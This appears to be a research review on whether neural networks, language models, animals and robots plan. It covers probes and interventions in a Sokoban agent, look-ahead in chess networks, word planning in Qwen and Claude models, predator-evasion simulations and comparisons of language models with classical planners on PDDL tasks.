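Together, the predictions traced routes from boxes to targets. In some puzzles, the network first represented a short route that wouldn't work, then replaced it with a longer one. When the agent had five extra steps of computation, the routes predicted its later actions more accurately.

Bush and colleagues then built puzzles with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They added the probe's weights for "never" to the activations along the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. When they did this in the last layer, the agent walked the long way in 98.8% of cases and pushed a box the long way in 80.6%. Random weights of a similar size succeeded in 27.8% and 4.1% of cases. The 200 puzzles of each type were rotations and reflections of only 25 designs.

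The plans also became readable at about the point in training when the network began to benefit from extra thinking time. This makes it more likely that the plans explain the benefit.

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues ran similar tests on much harder, standard puzzles. The scores in the second column, out of 100, combine the share of a probe's predictions that are correct with the share of real cases it finds.

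| What the probe predicts | Prediction score | Interventions that changed the action as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 49.3% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3 | 7.1% |
| Next box the agent will move | 74.2 | 5.5% |
| Next target the agent will fill | 54.3 | 4.6% |

The last three probes predicted the future quite well, but changing the activations they read had little effect. This supports the objection that probes can find information a network doesn't use. Changes based on the box probe worked much better, and their success rate rose to 82.5% when the researchers counted a change to any other direction that didn't create an obvious dead end as a success. Changes often failed when they would have pushed a box somewhere it could never leave.

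A failed intervention can also be misleading. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, later found the activations that store the agent's future moves. Changing these directly succeeded in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% for interventions using the earlier probe, on the same kind of measure. The probe had partly relied on activations that accompanied the plan but didn't control it. The 53.2% figure understates the importance of the activations that store the moves, because they affect the next move only when the agent isn't pushing a box.

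### How the network builds a route

The 2025 study also explains much of how the network plans. The network stores routes in grids of numbers, with one grid for each direction. A high number on a square in the "right" grid means that when a box is on that square, the agent will push it right.

The network starts with short pieces of route beside the boxes and targets. Its weights extend these pieces by a few squares at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. An obstacle produces a negative number, which spreads back along the route and erases it, so another route can replace it. When two routes leave a box in different directions, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

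Taufeeque and colleagues tested this last step with a puzzle that had two equally good routes. Both were active at first, but one soon disappeared. When the researchers removed the connections through which the routes suppress each other, both stayed active. They studied one network in detail and found the same main parts in four others they had trained separately.

These findings weaken the 2024 study's tentative conclusion that the network doesn't search. The network represents alternative partial routes and selects between them but, unlike a conventional planner, it doesn't seem to estimate the reward each route would bring. It usually selects the shorter route because that route connects a box to a target sooner.

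The network had also learned when to give up a little reward for more time to plan, although nobody had programmed it to calculate the value of computation. Taufeeque and colleagues noticed in 2024 that the agent sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, even though every step reduced its reward. Its plans were worse than usual when it started a circle, and they improved faster while it walked than at comparable moments elsewhere. When the researchers made the agent wait for six steps at the start, about 75% of the early circles disappeared.

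This ability has limits that explicit search doesn't share. In a long zigzag corridor, the network succeeded on grids up to 15 squares wide and failed on larger ones, however long it ran. A conventional search program with enough time and memory would find the route. The network had learned a planning method, but training had tuned it to small boards. When the researchers made the route-extending weights 1.4 times as large in 2025, the network solved a puzzle on a 40 × 40 grid.

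### Look-ahead in chess networks

Chess is a harder test, because the consequences of a move depend on the opponent's replies. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network from the chess engine Leela, without its search. They chose tactical puzzles with one best line of play that was hard to evaluate without considering later moves. In one test, they replaced the activations for a single square with those from a different position. This disrupted the network's choice of first move most when the square was one where a piece would land later in the best line. Removing one connection that carried information between squares also made the correct first move much less likely.

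The network's first move therefore depends on information about later ones. But Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play in each puzzle, so they didn't test whether the network compares several. They also point out that chess may favour look-ahead unusually strongly. Cruz extended the work in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) and found that Leela's network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. He also reports evidence that it considers more than one sequence of moves, although its look-ahead varies greatly between positions.

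A network can look ahead and still choose the wrong move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) applies the tests of Jenner and colleagues to puzzles whose solutions a chess network "forgets". The paper attributes the failures to learned preferences that override the look-ahead.

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) traced the calculations of BT4, a later Leela network, in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*. They trained simplified replacements for its layers, which approximate each layer's output using only a few active features at a time. Many of these features have recognisable meanings, such as an enemy knight or a square where the queen could give checkmate. They removed features and measured the effect on each possible move to map the calculations that supported that move.

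In one position, White could checkmate immediately by capturing on h7 with the queen. The network gave that move a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture and 26.1% for another queen move. Lin and colleagues traced the mistake to features that gave too much weight to a defensive problem involving one of the pawns. Miłosz and colleagues found that such failures are rare in another chess network, but a planner that searched just one move ahead would never miss an immediate checkmate, because it would use the rules to check whether each move ends the game.

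Lin and colleagues found that the calculations for different candidate moves run largely in parallel. This is weaker evidence of search than it may seem, because any network that gives a probability for every move has to evaluate many moves in one pass. To count as search, the calculations would also have to represent what follows each move.

### A foraging agent with a limited view

Sokoban and chess networks can see the whole board. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan, 2026) studies an agent that sees only its immediate surroundings. The agent must find food and water on a 96 × 96 grid while avoiding predators. Food grows in scattered patches, which run out as the agent eats and slowly refill. Whenever the agent dies, it starts again in a new arena. Its recurrent network learned without a model of the environment, but the researchers also trained the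 network to track the agent's position.

The agent first explored in loops that returned to its starting point. It then moved mainly between patches it had already found, preferring those it had visited recently or that had supplied more food. The researchers could use its activations to predict its position accurately at least 50 to 100 steps ahead. They interpret this as strong evidence of planning.

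But an agent with a fixed habit could be just as predictable. For example, it might always walk to the patch it visited most recently. A decoder given the positions of the agent and the patch can then predict the next 50 steps, even if the agent chooses each step separately and never represents the whole route. Simmons-Edler and colleagues acknowledge that behaviour alone can't easily separate planning from such heuristics. Their decoder was also a recurrent network, which could compute more of the prediction itself than a simple probe can. A better test would be to change the activations that predict the agent's destination and see whether the agent goes somewhere else.

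The evidence for memory is stronger, because agents without it performed poorly and soon died. An agent might therefore need to remember its surroundings even in tasks that don't require planning.

### Choosing words in advance

A language model writes one token at a time, but the right token often depends on a word that comes later. Hanna and Ameisen describe an experiment at Anthropic in which Lindsey and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Haiku wrote a second line that ended in "rabbit". The researchers found a feature representing the rhyming word before the model wrote that word. When they changed such features, both the final word and the words leading up to it changed.

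Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same ability in five open Qwen-3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. They divide planning a word into two parts. In forward planning, a representation of the future word causes the model to produce it later. In backward planning, that representation also shapes the words before it, so that the future word fits. If the planned word is "accountant", for example, the model has to write "an" first.

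The simplest task used sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". All the models did well when the correct article was "a", which is much more common in English. When it was "an", the two smallest models always chose "a", the middle two did better, and only the largest was right more than 80% of the time. In another task, the models had to continue a sentence about five dogs, four of which had left. Some smaller models wrote "there are 1 dog", so they had computed the number but hadn't used it to choose the verb.

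Hanna and Ameisen found features for words such as "accountant" that were active before the model produced the article. Switching these features off made "an" less likely. Making them five times as strong where a model had failed made "an" much more likely, even in the models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. These smaller models therefore had part of the mechanism but could not yet use it reliably. The same changes had almost no effect when the answer was "a", perhaps because a model can usually get that right by choosing the more common word.

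The models planned much less when they wrote poetry. The largest model completed couplets with a proper rhyme about 60% of the time. It usually began the second line with little sign of a plan. Near the end of that line, it retrieved the sound it needed from the end of the first line and found a matching word.

Hanna and Ameisen tested this by weakening the features for the original rhyme and strengthening those for a different one. The larger models then produced the new rhyme in up to about 40% of cases, which is evidence of forward planning. The earlier words in the line also changed, but the changes didn't make the new rhyme more likely. A model steered towards that rhyme was as likely to produce it after the original words as after the new ones.

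In a small minority of couplets, the larger models had features for a specific later word. Strengthening these features in ordinary prose sometimes produced a whole suitable phrase, such as "in the night". Both kinds of planning increased with model size, and forward planning appeared first. But even at 14 billion parameters, planning several tokens ahead was still rare.

These results show that scale can produce internal planning, at least within one family of models. They may be weak evidence about today's largest models, which are probably much bigger than the ones studied and which researchers often can't examine in this way. Claude 3.5 Haiku had already shown longer-range planning than the Qwen models. Training may matter as well as size. In ordinary training, a language model predicts each word from the correct previous words, even where it would have chosen worse ones, so failing to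 plan doesn't affect the text it has to continue. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs could create more pressure to plan.

Choosing "an" because "accountant" will follow also involves very little planning. The model represents one future word and chooses one earlier word to fit it. The experiments don't show it comparing several possible sentences, which explicit planning would require.

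### What practice changes in people

Psychologists also have to infer planning from indirect evidence. In a well-known experiment, people make two choices in a row. Suppose symbol A usually leads to a red room and symbol B usually leads to a blue one, and a second choice inside the room may earn money. A participant picks A, happens to end up in the blue room, and wins. Someone who repeats rewarded choices out of habit would pick A again, while a planner would pick B because it leads to the blue room more reliably.

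People behave as though they use a mixture of planning and habit, according to the review by Kuperwajs and colleagues. But this interpretation has the same weakness as behavioural tests of networks, because a sophisticated habit can look like planning, and someone who plans with a mistaken idea of the task can seem to be acting out of habit.

Brain recordings are closer to a probe. When a rat pauses at a junction in a maze, activity in its hippocampus represents places further along the possible paths, and this activity closely matches where the rat goes next. In people, researchers have detected sequences of imagined steps, with either 40 to 200 milliseconds or about 800 milliseconds between steps. Some of this activity occurs when people receive a reward or rest between choices. The brain could learn habits from these simulations as well as from real experience, much as a trained network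 can learn from a planner's answers.

Practice gradually moves people from deliberation towards habit in some simple laboratory tasks. Researchers have long disputed whether it does the same in complex games. In 1946, the psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess players to think aloud and found no difference in how stronger and weaker players searched, but the stronger players remembered positions better. In 1973, Chase and Simon found that players remembered legal positions better than scrambled ones, and proposed that people store familiar patterns of pieces.

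Later experiments gave conflicting results about what makes experts better. Some found no difference in search between experts and novices. Others tried to disrupt search by making people play quickly or count backwards, and this affected experts more than novices. One proposed compromise is that novices become experts by searching better, and experts then become grandmasters by recognising patterns better.

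Van Opheusden and colleagues (2023) studied the question with a simpler game, in which players try to line up four pieces on a 4 × 9 board. The game has about 1.2 × 10<sup>16</sup> unfinished positions, too many for anyone to memorise. The researchers fitted a computer model to each person's moves. The model scores a position by the patterns on the board, sometimes misses a pattern, and searches ahead from the most promising moves. The models fitted to experts searched more deeply and missed fewer patterns than those fitted to novices.

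This is good evidence that practice can deepen planning, provided the model is a reasonable description of how people think. Practice improved both pattern recognition and search, so people didn't simply replace search with pattern recognition. Simple laboratory tasks may give different results because they repeat the same few situations, for which a stored response is enough, while a player of the four-in-a-row game keeps meeting new positions.

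Experts also seem to be better at choosing when to plan. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe a study of 12.5 million online chess games, in which researchers used the chess engine Stockfish to estimate how much a deeper search would improve the move in each position. Players spent more time on positions where further thought would help more, and this tendency was stronger in better players.

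## Robots, richer senses and larger sets of actions

A robot can sometimes look at what it would otherwise have to predict. The delivery robot at the locked door can't see inside, so it relies on a 30% chance that somebody will answer. If the door had a window, the robot could ring if somebody was at the desk and otherwise take the back corridor, a short rule that requires no simulation. Ringing would then earn 9 points and the corridor 6, for an average of 6.9, compared with 6 for the best choice without the window.

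A better view can also give the robot more to consider. If it could see the whole floor, it might notice two more routes, a second robot heading for the lift, and a colleague who could sign for the parcel. An arm would give it more options at every step, such as opening doors or moving a trolley out of the way. Better sensors and more kinds of action might therefore make planning either more or less useful.

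### Looking instead of predicting

When Brooks wrote "Intelligence without representation" (1991), many robots used their sensors to build a detailed internal model, planned with that model, and then acted. Brooks argued that a robot can instead use the world as its own model, checking its surroundings with its sensors rather than relying on a stored map that may be out of date. His robots had several layers, each connecting sensors to movement. One layer might steer away from obstacles while another headed for distant open space.

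A historical study that borrows his title, *Intelligence without Representation*, quotes him as saying that a robot can have partial models of the world. He was replying to critics, who often took him to mean that a robot should have no representation of the world. He did reject explicit goal representations and models that identify and track every object. On this view, a robot could presumably remember that a door was locked without keeping a map of the building.

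*Pengi* (Agre and Chapman, 1987) applied a similar idea to the video game Pengo. Spector's *Situated Activity* describes the game as a maze of ice blocks in which bees chase a penguin and kill it if they get close. Both the penguin and the bees can change the maze by kicking blocks to make them slide, so a plan for the next ten moves could be useless after two. Agre and Chapman's program, Pengi, therefore decides what to do from moment to moment and has no explicit model of the world. It picks out objects by their current role, such as "the bee that is chasing me", so the same rule works for any bee in that role.

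Agre and Chapman argued that improvisation comes before planning, because even someone with a plan has to keep deciding what to do now. They didn't deny that people often make and follow plans. The video game Pengo suits a program that improvises, such as their Pengi, because the screen shows the whole maze and most dangers are close by. It is less clear how Pengi's approach would work for a robot whose next mistake won't matter until an hour later, when it finds the lift full.

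An agent that sees the present perfectly may still do badly if it can't anticipate what comes next. *Learning Vision-based Pursuit-Evasion Robot Policies* (2023) compared policies for a robot that chases another robot. In one experiment, the evader wove along a regular path whose pattern of turns and straight sections varied between runs. Every pursuer received the evader's exact relative position, so better sensing can't explain the differences in their performance.

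The purely reactive pursuer trailed behind the evader. A pursuer with a memory of earlier positions did better but still couldn't reliably estimate where the evader was going. Training with the evader's future path as extra information then taught the policy to infer the evader's intentions and behave more strategically. The pursuer needed to predict, but it learned to do so in training and didn't compare several possible chases before each move. An agent can therefore benefit from prediction without planning explicitly.

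### How far the prey can see

Mugan and MacIver's *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators* (2020) tested the opposite argument, that seeing further makes planning more valuable. They simulated a prey animal crossing a 15 × 15 grid to reach safety, which took at least 14 moves. A predator chased it directly three-quarters of the time and moved at random otherwise, and was on average 1.5 times as fast as the prey.

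One version of the prey planned with a form of Monte Carlo tree search. Before each move, it simulated between 1 and 5,000 future states, using an exact map of the grid and an accurate model of the predator. When it couldn't see the predator, it considered where the predator might be. The other version acted from habit. It chose a complete path that had worked before and followed it to the end, wherever the predator went. In Northwestern Engineering's *Hunting in Savanna-like Landscapes May Have Poured Jet Fuel on Brain Evolution* (2020), MacIver compares such habits to typing an old password after changing it.

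Mugan and MacIver first varied how far the prey could see on an open grid, from one cell to five. They then let the prey see any distance except through obstacles, and varied the amount of clutter. They measured clutter by entropy, which is 0 for an empty grid and rises as the numbers of blocked and open cells become more equal. The table lists the approximate share of blocked cells at each entropy level.

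| Environment | Planning compared with habit |
|---|---|
| Open grid, view of one to five cells | No significant difference at any range |
| Up to 5% of cells blocked, unlimited range | No significant difference |
| 8% to 15% blocked, unlimited range | Planning significantly better |
| 19% to 32% blocked, unlimited range | No significant difference |

On the open grid, simulating more futures improved survival more when the prey could see further. But the successful routes were nearly all alike and followed the edge of the grid, so a prey that reused a stored route from the planner's own successes did about as well as one that planned at every step. Planning was useful there for finding a route, but the prey didn't have to plan again during the escape.

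Heavy clutter also left only a few sensible routes. In moderate clutter, the prey could hide behind an obstacle or lure the predator to one side. The best move then depended on where the predator had just gone, which no fixed path could take into account.

Prey needed a long view to gain this advantage. When Mugan and MacIver limited the prey's sight to one, three or five cells in the grids with the most varied escape routes, planning became much less effective. The survival rate of prey that planned no longer differed significantly from that of habit-driven prey with a long view. Mugan and MacIver had also reported in *How Sensory Ecology Affects the Utility of Planning* (2018) that extra planning made a negligible difference to prey with a short visual range.

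These experiments varied sight, clutter and the amount of planning separately, so they show clearly how each affects the others. They are much less informative about trained networks, because a network can look at the predator before every move, whereas the habit-driven prey ignored it after setting off. Mugan and MacIver deliberately avoided training a policy by trial and error, because a difference in performance might then have come from a difference in what the two kinds of prey knew. But their design leaves out the most important competitor to planning, a policy that responds to what it sees.

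The exact map also favoured the planner. But even with 5,000 simulated states, the planner looked only about six moves ahead, less than half the shortest route, so a deeper search might have done better. A bigger grid would have modelled life on land better, since animals can see roughly 100 times further there than in water, but Mugan and MacIver could increase visual range only 15-fold. They estimate that a 20 × 20 grid would have raised the number of states from about 10<sup>36</sup> to 10<sup>52</sup>.

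The prey could get the benefit by planning only some of the time. Mugan and MacIver scored each cell by how well connected it was, giving a high score to a cell whose neighbours also had many connections. A third version of the prey relied on habit in poorly connected areas, such as along a wall, and planned when it entered and crossed well-connected ones. In complex grids, its survival rate wasn't significantly different from that of the prey that always planned, though a small loss could have gone undetected. Labiosa and Hanna's agents also learned when to plan, but they were guided by the policy's uncertainty, while this prey switched based on the connectivity of its surroundings alone.

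Reptiles are a difficult case for the theory. Many live on land and see well, yet there is less evidence of planning in reptiles than in mammals and birds. Mugan and MacIver suggest that planning may also require a large, fast brain. Warm-blooded animals have larger brains for their body size, and warmth makes those brains run faster. An agent that sees well might therefore still do better with habits than with planning if it thinks too slowly.

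### Planning before the next step

A simulation can pause while the prey plans its next move. *Achieving mouse-level strategic evasion performance using real-time computational planning* (Espinosa, Wink and colleagues, 2022) moved the chase into a real arena, 2.34 metres across, with obstacles on a grid of 330 hexagonal cells. A live mouse had to reach a reward while a robot chased it and delivered a puff of air if the two came within 27.5 centimetres of each other. Two trained mice made 230 crossings and avoided the puff in 86% of them.

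The researchers then replaced the mice with a computer-controlled prey that moved at the mice's average speed of 0.76 metres per second. The cells were 0.11 metres apart, so the planner had about 150 milliseconds to choose each move. On the available hardware, this was enough time to examine roughly 1,000 branches of possible future moves.

In simulation, a standard planner needed 175,000 branches per decision to match the mice, far more than it could examine in time. A new planner needed about 100. It found where the arena's connectedness changed sharply, such as at the edge of a hiding place, and considered only direct routes between those points. In 100 real runs with each planner, both could complete the task, but only the new one survived about as often as the mice.

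Both planners received the same map and the same model of the robot's behaviour, so the improvement came from better choices about which futures to examine. The standard planner would also have met the deadline on hardware 175 times as fast. A search that seems impractical for a robot may therefore become practical with a better algorithm or a faster machine.

Espinosa and colleagues didn't test a learned policy. They point out that a policy usually learns from its failures, but a real prey animal can't learn from being eaten. In simulation, an agent can fail thousands of times before it has to cope with a real robot. *Of Mice and Machines* (2025) describes a simulated copy of the arena in which a reinforcement-learning agent scores +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a puff. Like the mouse, the agent can locate the predator only when it is in view. This practice helps only as far as the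 simulated robot behaves like the real one.

### Choosing among hundreds of actions

Search takes much more computation when an agent has more actions to choose from. Going from 35 possible actions per step to 500 raises the number of five-step sequences from about 53 million to about 31 trillion. Even an agent that never looks ahead may struggle to pick one good action from 500.

Dividing a choice into parts can make it easier. Suppose the delivery robot can move any of 20 objects to any of 20 places. It could choose from a list of all 400 moves, or it could start from a template such as "move [object] to [place]", called an action schema, and fill in the blanks one at a time. It would then consider 20 objects and then 20 places, or 40 options in all.

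In *The Cognitive Bandwidth Bottleneck*, Xu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) compared lists with schemas using 16 language models. They ran 100 tasks in each of several text environments and stopped each attempt after 30 steps. WebShop is a simulated online shop, ALFWorld consists of household tasks, and SciWorld consists of science experiments. They tested only schemas in a fourth environment, TextCraft, where agents make items from ingredients.

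The scores below are out of 100 and averaged over the 16 models. They are success rates for ALFWorld and average rewards for the other two.

| Environment | Actions in the list | Schemas | Score with list | Score with schemas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 3–10 | 2 | 24.9 | 23.3 |
| ALFWorld | 30–40 | 11 | 49.6 | 16.2 |
| SciWorld | 400–600 | 26 | 39.0 | 47.1 |

Lists scored 33.4 points higher than schemas in ALFWorld, but schemas scored about 8 points higher in SciWorld, where 13 of the 16 models did better with them. Two of those models have identical SciWorld scores, which may be a copying error, but the average advantage of schemas is still about 7 points if one of the two is excluded.

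Xu and colleagues conclude that the better method changes from lists to schemas somewhere between about 35 and 500 actions. They didn't measure the exact number, and the number of actions probably isn't the only cause. If it were, lists should have had their biggest advantage in WebShop, where they are shortest, but they led by only 1.6 points. The environments also differ in their goals and in how hard it is to fill in a template correctly. In ALFWorld, a model that writes its own commands can easily produce one that the environment doesn't accept, and such errors were more common with schemas. In SciWorld, most models made fewer invalid or repetitive moves with schemas.

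Xu and colleagues tested the effect of list length separately. They took ALFWorld, which has about 32 valid actions, and added plausible but useless ones until the list contained 1,024. Success rates fell as the list grew, even though the tasks stayed the same. This shows that longer lists are harder for models to read. Because none of the added actions could help, the experiment didn't test what happens when an agent gains hundreds of useful abilities.

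The effect of model capacity depended on what a model was good at. For models that were good at choosing from a list but poor at completing schemas, the list remained better even with 1,024 entries. For models that were good at both, schemas could overtake lists as the number of useless actions grew. Xu and colleagues counted a model as good with lists if it succeeded in more than 50% of the original ALFWorld tasks using them, and as good with schemas if it succeeded in more than 25%. Kimi-K2 was good at both, scoring 69% with lists and 35% with schemas. Stronger general ability can therefore delay the point at which schemas become better, while skill with schemas makes it come sooner.

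To explain the results, they propose that each model has a fixed "cognitive bandwidth" and fails when a task's combined demands exceed it. Reading the list, choosing an approach and completing a schema all add to the demand. But they don't measure the bandwidth or the demands, so this explanation fits the pattern but is untested. They also credit training on tools for the success of Kimi-K2 and LongCat with schemas. This is plausible, since using a tool also involves filling in blanks, but those models differ from the others in many other ways. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may handle much longer lists.

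Extra reasoning before each action helped less than better skill at using schemas. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out long reasoning, succeeded in 65% of ALFWorld tasks with the list, compared with 50% for DeepSeek-V3. With schemas, the rates were 14% and 7%. Even with reasoning, the score was very low, presumably because the main problem was writing a valid command.

A model can complete a schema without comparing possible futures, even though the paper refers to "planning with schemas". The experiments show that an agent with many possible actions needs a good way to describe them. An agent that searches ahead would also need one, or a way to shorten the list of actions first, as the mobile charger did.

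### From camera images to movements

A robot arm can move in far more than 500 ways, yet many modern robots control their arms without search. They use a vision-language-action model, a network that takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movement commands. Developers usually start with a network already trained on images and text, then train it further on recordings of robots at work, often operated by a person.

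Suppose the delivery robot's arm has to put a red parcel in a tray:

1. The network divides each camera image into small patches and converts every patch into a list of numbers.
2. It converts the words of the instruction into lists of numbers too, and often receives the current position of the arm as well.
3. Its layers combine this information, so the words "red parcel" can give more influence to the patches that show the parcel.
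4. It produces the next movement, for example as three numbers for the change in the hand's position, three for its rotation, and one for the gripper.
5. The arm moves, the cameras take new images, and the process begins again.

If each of those seven numbers can take 256 values, there are about 7 × 10<sup>16</sup> possible movements. The network doesn't have to consider them all, because it can choose the numbers one at a time, with 256 options for each. Some models instead start with random numbers and refine them over several rounds into a smooth movement. Neither method compares predicted outcomes, so the network doesn't plan explicitly, though it may plan internally like the Sokoban network.

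Many of these models produce a series of movements at once. A series of 50, at 50 movements per second, lasts one second. A robot that completes the series before using new images can't respond if the parcel slips during that second. A shorter series lets it react sooner but requires the network to run more often. This is the choice that Kinny and Georgeff studied in Tileworld, but here the timescale is much shorter.

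For longer tasks, some systems have one part that reads the instruction and writes one subgoal at a time. Given "clear the mailroom table", it might write "pick up the red parcel", and the movement network then works from that subgoal until it gets the next one. This isn't explicit planning, because the system doesn't compare the subgoal with alternatives, but the subgoal can still help by specifying which part of the task the movement network is working on.

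Small improvements at each stage matter more in longer tasks because errors accumulate, as they do in a learned model's predictions. Raising the success rate of each stage from 95% to 98% increases the success rate of the whole task from about 90% to 96% if it has two stages, but from about 60% to 82% if it has ten. A test that uses only short tasks could therefore miss most of the benefit of a subgoal.

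Using subgoals also adds training data, because somebody has to label the recordings with them. Suppose a robot succeeds in 50% of tasks when its network learns without these labels, 65% when the network learns from the labels but writes no subgoals while working, and 70% when it also writes them. If researchers compared only the first and last figures, they would attribute all 20 points to writing subgoals, although 15 came from training on the labels. They can separate the two effects by running the same trained network with and without writing subgoals. If a new version also has an extra camera, they need to test that separately, because a better view of the gripper could improve every stage without any change in planning.

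### Planning with a learned visual model

A robot can also learn a world model from video and use it to plan. The designers give it a picture of the desired result, such as a parcel in a tray. A network called an encoder converts this picture and the current camera image into lists of numbers, and a second network predicts how the current list would change after a given movement. The robot then looks for movements whose predicted list is close to the goal's list.

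Suppose the lists had only two numbers, with the current image at (0, 0) and the goal at (3, 4). If one movement is predicted to lead to (3, 3) and another to (1, 0), the first is better because it ends 1 away from the goal instead of about 4.5. A real planner uses much longer lists and tests sequences of movements. It may start with random sequences, keep the best, generate new ones similar to them, and repeat several times. It then carries out the first movement of the best sequence, takes a new image, and plans again.

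Explicit planning like this can be slow. Testing 500 sequences of five movements in each of six rounds requires 15,000 predictions. At 1,000 predictions per second, planning would take 15 seconds before each movement, while a policy that ran in a tenth of a second would be 150 times faster.

Choosing movements by how close they bring the scene to the goal picture can also fail. If a box stands between the parcel and the tray, the arm may have to lift the parcel away from the tray before moving it closer. A planner that looks only a few movements ahead may reject that first step. An intermediate picture, with the parcel above the box, could solve the problem, but somebody or something has to choose it.

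LeCun argues that prediction and search are indispensable, mainly because of unfamiliar situations. A policy must already have learned a suitable response, whereas an agent with a good world model can work out the effects of actions it has never tried and use them to reach a new goal. He also objects to systems that spend the same amount of computation on every decision, since a planner can spend more on hard decisions than on easy ones.

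He doesn't think an agent should plan every movement. In a design he proposed in 2022, an agent can either act directly on a policy or search for the sequence of actions with the lowest predicted cost. It can also train the policy on the results of its searches, which is a form of amortised planning. The agent's world model predicts an abstract description of what will happen, so it can leave out irrelevant details.

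Researchers who scale up direct policies can reasonably reply that a learned world model can also fail in unfamiliar situations, as the maze results of Hamrick and colleagues suggest. If a robot has never handled a wet cardboard box, more search won't correct its model's predictions about lifting one, and may even lead the robot to choose a movement because the model wrongly predicts that it will work. More varied training data could improve the policy directly, and a policy that receives new images many times a second can correct small mistakes before they grow.

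The reply is weaker when the parts of a situation are familiar but the combination is new. A robot may have learned how boxes, doors and trolleys behave but never had to move a trolley to reach a box that is holding a door shut. A world model could predict each step correctly, and a search could find the right order. A policy would need to have learned a rule that covers the new combination, or to plan internally.

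The predator experiments only partly support LeCun's side, because the researchers gave their planners an accurate map and a model of the opponent. The experiments show what planning can add once an agent has a good world model, but not how easily a robot could learn one.

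## Language models tested on planning problems

Formal planning tasks specify exactly what each action does, which makes them a cleaner test of whether a language model can work out a long sequence of actions. A robot that plans with a learned world model, by contrast, may fail because that world model is wrong.

### What a formal planning task contains

*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) uses the example of a truck that has to deliver a package to London. Researchers usually write such tasks in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which sets out the starting state, the goal and every type of action. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can take it, and effects, which change the state. Suppose the truck and the package both start in Paris:

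| Action | Preconditions | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Load the package | Truck and package are in the same city | Truck in Paris, package in truck |
| Drive to London | A road joins the truck's city to London | Truck in London, package in truck |
| Unload the package | Package is in the truck | Truck in London, package in London |

A validator is a program that goes through a plan one action at a time. It checks each action's preconditions against the current state, applies the effects, and accepts the plan if the final state meets the goal. If a plan has the truck drive from Paris to London before the package is loaded, the validator rejects it at the loading step, however sensible the plan sounds, because the package is still in Paris.

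In satisficing planning, any valid plan is acceptable, even one with unnecessary steps. Optimal planning requires a shortest plan, which is much harder to find.

A valid plan doesn't prove that the agent planned explicitly. An agent that always loads, drives and unloads would solve this task without considering any alternative.

### Why early models seemed unable to plan

In 2022, Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues introduced PlanBench, a set of planning tests for language models. *PDDLCoder* (2026) notes that PlanBench prompts include the actions with their preconditions and effects, so the models didn't have to infer the rules. The tasks were also small. Those in Blocksworld, a block-stacking puzzle, had at most five blocks and could be solved in 16 steps or fewer.

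Language models often wrote plausible plans that failed validation. They did even worse when researchers disguised the names of actions and objects, although this leaves the problem itself unchanged. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) summarises later results. Written reasoning helped in Blocksworld only with prompts tailored closely to the problem. Asking a model to criticise its own plan made the plan worse, whereas feedback from a reliable external checker improved it.

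Kambhampati's group concluded in 2024 that language models can't plan by themselves but can help by proposing plans for other programs to check. The same year, the group found that OpenAI's o1 models, which write long reasoning before they answer, did much better than earlier models but were still unreliable on larger or disguised problems. The group's conclusion fitted the models of the time, but it didn't establish what larger or differently trained models would do.

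### A comparison with classical planners

Corrêa and colleagues set a much harder test in a 2026 revision of their paper. They took eight domains (types of task) from a 2023 planning competition and generated 45 new tasks in each, so that models were unlikely to have seen the answers in training. The Blocksworld tasks had up to 477 blocks, and some needed plans of more than 1,000 steps. Each model received the PDDL files, two solved examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt and no tools, and a validator checked its plan.

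The competing classical planners search for a plan, using an estimate of the remaining distance to the goal to choose which states to explore next. Each planner had 30 minutes, one processor core and 8 GiB of memory per task. The strongest, Scorpion Maidu, had won the competition's satisficing track.

The table gives the number of tasks solved out of 45. In the last two columns, random strings replace all the names, which makes no difference to a classical planner.

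| Domain | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5, random names | Gemini 3.1 Pro, random names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (stacking blocks) | 29 | 21 | 34 | 12 | 31 |
| Childsnack (making sandwiches) | 23 | 38 | 44 | 33 | 40 |
| Floortile (painting a floor) | 21 | 10 | 25 | 3 | 18 |
| Miconic (running a lift) | 45 | 35 | 36 | 28 | 35 |
| Rovers (directing planetary rovers) | 31 | 14 | 16 | 10 | 15 |
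| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 22 | 15 | 15 | 7 | 14 |
| Spanner (collecting tools) | 30 | 45 | 45 | 38 | 44 |
| Transport (delivering packages) | 33 | 27 | 30 | 21 | 34 |
| Total out of 360 | 234 | 205 | 245 | 152 | 231 |

Progress between generations was very fast. GPT-3.5 solved no tasks, GPT-4.1 solved 20, and GPT-5 solved 205. Corrêa and colleagues think the last increase probably came from training GPT-5 specifically on problems that require reasoning.

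Gemini's lead over Scorpion Maidu is too small to mean much. Gemini solved four more Transport tasks with random names than with meaningful ones, which suggests that chance alone can move a score by several tasks. The three classical planners in the study also had different strengths. Their best scores in each domain add up to 253, so running all three on every task would have solved at least that many. The same sum for the language models is 247. The results are good evidence that the best language models had caught up with classical planners on this benchmark, but weak evidence that they had moved ahead.

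Classical planners kept a clear lead in Miconic, Rovers and Sokoban, and a narrow one in Transport. The language models did best in Childsnack and Spanner, where plans repeat the same pattern of actions many times.

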